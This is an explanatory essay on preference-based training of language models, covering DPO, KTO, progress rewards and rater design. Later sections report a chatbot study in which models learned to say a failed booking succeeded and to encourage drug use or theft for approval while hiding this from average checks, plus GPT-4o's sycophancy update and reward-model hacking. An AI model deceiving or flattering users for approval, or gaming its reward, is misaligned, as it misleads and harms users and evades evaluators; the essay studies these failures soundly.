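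Suppose a user's request is ambiguous, and the model can answer it directly or ask what the user means.

| First reply | Worth now | Worth later | Total | A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 5 | 0 | 5 | −4 |
| Clarifying question | 1 | 8 | 9 | 0 |

A rater who judges only the reply on the screen picks the direct answer 98% of the time, while one who judges by optimal advantage picks the question equally often. A model trained to maximise the fitted score will learn whatever behaviour the rater preferred, so it learns the better behaviour only if the rater considered what would follow each reply.

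If raters judge only the reply on the screen, a designer might try to correct for this by adding up the scores of successive replies. Comparisons between replies to one prompt don't provide enough information to do this. Once the user has answered the clarifying question, the conversation is in a new state, and comparisons there show only the differences between the possible replies' scores. The best reply could score 8, 3 or 13, and the model would fit the comparisons equally well. If it scored 3, the clarifying question would total 4, which is less than the direct answer. Comparing whole conversations that begin with the same prompt would remove this ambiguity.

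### What raters see when they judge a question

To judge a clarifying question by its advantage, a rater has to guess how the user would answer and how well the model would use that answer. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that raters often don't do this and instead prefer a complete answer that presumes too much. GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football" when asked a question in which the word was ambiguous.

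Under one proposal, raters answer the model's clarifying question themselves and read its next reply before judging whether the question was better than a direct answer. Suppose three users mean different things by the same request. A direct answer satisfies only one of them, while a good question can lead to a right answer for all three, so the question is preferred. If all three mean the same thing and both approaches succeed, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages needless questions. Since the later reply comes from a trained model rather than an ideal one, these labels are closer to Q^π than to Q*.

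Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on short factual questions with three base models. After training on these labels, the models' answers matched what users wanted 4 to 5% better than after training on ordinary labels. The models also became better at deciding whether to ask. But programs played the users and produced the labels, so the experiment shows that looking ahead is useful, but not how often human raters do it. In the delivery game people did look past the end of a path, although the map showed them where the van was going.

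Most later work also uses simulated users and a signal that covers more of the conversation. In an experiment in *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (2025), one language model scored single replies and another scored whole conversations of five turns. Optimising single replies could make the conversation worse, because some replies were acceptable on their own but harmful over the five turns. *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL* (2025) gives the model a problem in pieces and rewards only the final answer. In some runs it withholds a piece and rewards the model for declining to answer.

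*Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) scores each clarifying question by adding the information it yields immediately to an estimate of what the conversation can still achieve, much like the 1 + 8 in the example. A question that yields nothing new gets the average estimate for that point in the conversation, minus a penalty for the wasted turn.

A good final result doesn't show that the model asked well. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a benchmark of when models ask for clarification, found that some models often identified what the user meant but scored poorly overall because of high costs or penalties. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash did well at low cost.

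Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues write in the 2026 version of their paper that, to their knowledge, developers have not yet widely adopted human preferences over whole conversations for training.

### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the separate reward model. It starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximise

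expected r(x, y) − β × (divergence of π from π_ref)

Here π_ref is the model before this stage of training, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy under this objective is

π*(x, y) = π_ref(x, y) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β log [π*(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)] + β log Z(x)

Calculating Z(x) would take a lot of computation, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the logistic rule compares two replies. The algorithm can therefore fit the policy directly to the choices, as Contrastive Preference Learning does for longer segments.

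Suppose the original model gives two replies equal probability, and raters pick the first 73% of the time, which implies that its reward is higher by 1. Training then makes the first reply e², or about 7.4, times as likely as the second if β = 0.5, but only 2.7 times as likely if β = 1. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model ranks wrongly, and a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning on summaries, dialogue and control of a text's sentiment.

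### An advantage for every token

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat each token as an action and the text so far as the state. They show that, for the best policy,

β log [π*(s, a) / π_ref(s, a)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is the optimal advantage, since adding a given token to a text always has the same result. Summing the advantages over a reply cancels the intermediate values and leaves the total reward minus the prompt's value, and that value is the same for both replies.

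This suggests that DPO can identify which words made a reply bad. Suppose a correct summary has a reward of 10 and one with a wrong salary has a reward of 2. If we ignore the penalty for moving away from π_ref, the wrong salary gets −8 and the other words get 0. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by changing a summary of a post about a job offer, raising the salary from $38,000 to $250,000 and turning the entry-level job into a management one. A model trained with DPO on whole summaries gave both errors low scores and barely changed the scores of the other words. A few examples like this are encouraging, but the researchers accept that they don't show how reliably the method finds mistakes.

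The result also explains why DPO often makes even the preferred replies less probable. Developers commonly train π_ref on those replies first, so the replies resemble samples from π_ref. The average of log(π / π_ref) over such samples starts at zero and can't be positive, so any change to the policy lowers it. DPO then moves probability from all the recorded replies to replies outside the training data.

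Token-level advantages don't solve the problem of the clarifying question. The proof assumes that the compared texts start in the same state and end where no more reward can follow, but more reward can follow a reply if the conversation continues. DPO can learn exactly which words of a presumptuous answer raters liked and still learn to give that answer instead of asking a clarifying question.

Later papers built on this reading. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that the logistic rule applied to tokens is equivalent to the regret model, and *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation* (2024) uses DPO to estimate how much each token contributes. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey, describes versions for multi-turn conversations. But Li and colleagues cite evidence that DPO and similar methods, which learn from a fixed set of comparisons,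 perform worse than reinforcement learning that trains on the model's own new replies.

### Good or bad, compared with what?

Users of a chatbot rarely compare two replies, but many press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a method for such labels. They named it after Kahneman and Tversky, whose prospect theory holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point. KTO defines the implied reward of a reply and the reference point as

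r̂(x, y) = log [π(x, y) / π_ref(x, y)]

z₀ = the average of r̂ over the replies the current model would give

Training then maximises

logistic(β(r̂ − z₀)) for a reply labelled good

logistic(β(z₀ − r̂)) for a reply labelled bad

Here logistic(u) is the probability that the logistic choice rule gives for a lead of u. Designers can weight the two kinds of label differently.

The reference point z₀ resembles V^π, the baseline in A^π. Both are averages over the learner's own choices, so r̂ − z₀ has the form of an advantage. The resemblance is looser in practice. Generating new replies to calculate z₀ would be slow, so KTO pairs prompts with replies to other prompts in the same small batch. It uses one estimate for the whole batch, while V^π has a separate value for each state.

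KTO also uses its baseline differently. In the advantage model, the baseline determines whether a person praises or blames, so the praised dog is eventually scolded for taking the long way round. In KTO, a label of "good" always raises the reply's probability, however much the model has improved since the user gave that label. The baseline, a reference point called z₀, affects only the size of the increase. With β = 1, a reply whose implied reward equals z₀ has about 14 times the influence of one whose implied reward is 4 above or below it.

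KTO isn't strictly a feedback model, because it doesn't maximise the probability of the observed labels. A designer could turn it into one by assuming that users label a reply good with probability logistic(β(r̂ − z₀)) and maximising the log probability of the observed labels. When Ethayarajh and colleagues tested this variation, the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 53.5% to 42.5%. This is possibly because KTO gives little weight to labels that strongly contradict the model, many of which may be mistakes, while the logarithm gives them full weight. Removing the reference point z₀ from KTO lowered the score to 49.5%.

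DPO scored 40.0% in the same comparison. In tests of models with 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO, and with one model it still did so after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. Most of the labels came from splitting up comparisons, with the preferred reply marked good and the other bad. These results show that KTO learns well from simple labels, but they are not evidence about how people decide to press thumbs-up.

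KTO is still in use. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) adapts it to language models that don't write from left to right, and *SLIME* (2026) describes it as performing as well as or better than DPO, even without paired data.

### Scoring a step of reasoning by its progress

A model that solves a mathematics problem may write dozens of steps before its answer, and one score at the end says little about which steps helped. An older approach has people mark each step as correct or not, which is a fixed verdict on the action. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's score should instead be the change it makes to the chance of reaching the right answer:

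A^μ(s, a) = (chance of success after the step) − (chance of success before it)

The chance of a correct answer depends on which policy finishes the solution, so the formula includes that policy, μ, called the prover. A program estimates the chance by having the prover complete the solution many times from each point and checking the answers.

Progress, the change in the chance of success that a step produces, is useful when a search can keep only a few partial solutions. Suppose one step lowers a solution's chance of success from 60% to 55%, and another raises a different solution's chance from 20% to 40%. Ranking by the chance of success alone keeps the first solution, even though the step made it worse. Setlur and colleagues combine the chance of success with progress, so the search is more likely to keep a promising new approach.

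The obvious prover is the model itself, but its own advantage adds nothing in reinforcement learning. If α is the weight on progress, each step's total score is

Q^π + α(Q^π − V^π) = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π

The last term depends only on the state, so it drops out of the average update, as v(s) did in COACH. This leaves the ordinary update multiplied by 1 + α.

A very strong prover gives nearly every step a progress score of zero because it can recover from any of them. A very weak prover does the same because it fails from everywhere. The best provers lie in between, and some that are weaker than the model can still help it improve. In tests with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, adding progress scores made search more than 8% more accurate than scoring only finished solutions. In reinforcement learning, adding them raised accuracy by more than 6% and required about a fifth to a sixth as much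 data.

Nobody praised or blamed anything in these experiments, so the results can't show that people judge by advantage. They show that an advantage can be a more informative signal than a forecast of success, and that how useful it is depends heavily on whose behaviour sets the baseline. A human trainer who can see how to rescue any mistake might have the same trouble as the very strong prover. According to Li and colleagues, most training on human preferences as of 2026 still relies on one score for the whole reply.

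### When users' approval becomes the reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

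OpenAI's checks before release did not include a test for flattery, and they did not catch the problem. Automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Focusing on short-term feedback repeats the mistake of γ = 0, with users as the raters. However, OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the case doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs ratings alone.

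In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had already studied the mechanism in isolation by repeatedly training a small chatbot with KTO on the approval of simulated users. In one setting, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip. In another setting, it learned to encourage users who wanted to use drugs or steal, because those users rewarded encouragement.

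When only 2% of users responded well to such encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints about their character and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked only average behaviour could easily miss this. The trained chatbots often scored no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect on the harmful behaviour, and using another language model to filter out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

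The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, and they accept that most real users are different. The experiments therefore show what training can do with such feedback, but they don't measure how common it is. They also show that choosing a better formula has limits. KTO treats approval as relative to a reference point instead of as a plain reward, and a different training method gave similar results in early tests. Neither could help when the user's approval depended on a false belief. The shopping chatbots of Liang and colleagues had the same problem.

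### Where human judgments remain

Language models are now trained on other signals as well as people's judgments. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that rewards based on checks a program can run, such as whether an answer is correct or code passes its tests, have become standard where available. For open-ended tasks, many developers have an AI judge check each reply against a written list of criteria. In its 2025 account, OpenAI described combining several signals, including whether replies are correct, safe and in line with its written principles, and whether users like them. Neither source specifies how much weight human judgments get in training the largest models.

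Baldo and colleagues, most of whom work at the health company Sword Health, argue that human comparisons are still valuable where quality is hard to put into words. Lists of criteria reward only what their writers thought to include, and the researchers cite a finding that psychiatrists agree poorly even when they rate replies with the same list. They train their own counselling model using a reward model, which they fit to clinical psychologists' preferences with the logistic rule.

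Training against the reward model helps only up to a point. As training continued, the reward model's scores for the counselling model kept rising, but performance on a separate test of counselling peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. The share of replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. By the end of a similar experiment with creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt.

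Their remedy uses AI raters to detect such habits. Every five training steps, a language model reads a sample of replies and lists any bad patterns that the reward model seems to favour. A second model then checks every reply for the listed patterns, and the reply loses 0.5 points for each match. With these penalties, the counselling score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.80. The psychologists' preferences still defined a good reply, while the AI raters limited how far training could exploit those preferences.

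Even a careful rater would struggle to find some of these faults by comparing two replies to one prompt. One reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, so a psychologist who sees it has no reason to object. It becomes a fault only when the policy opens most replies that way, which a single comparison can't show.
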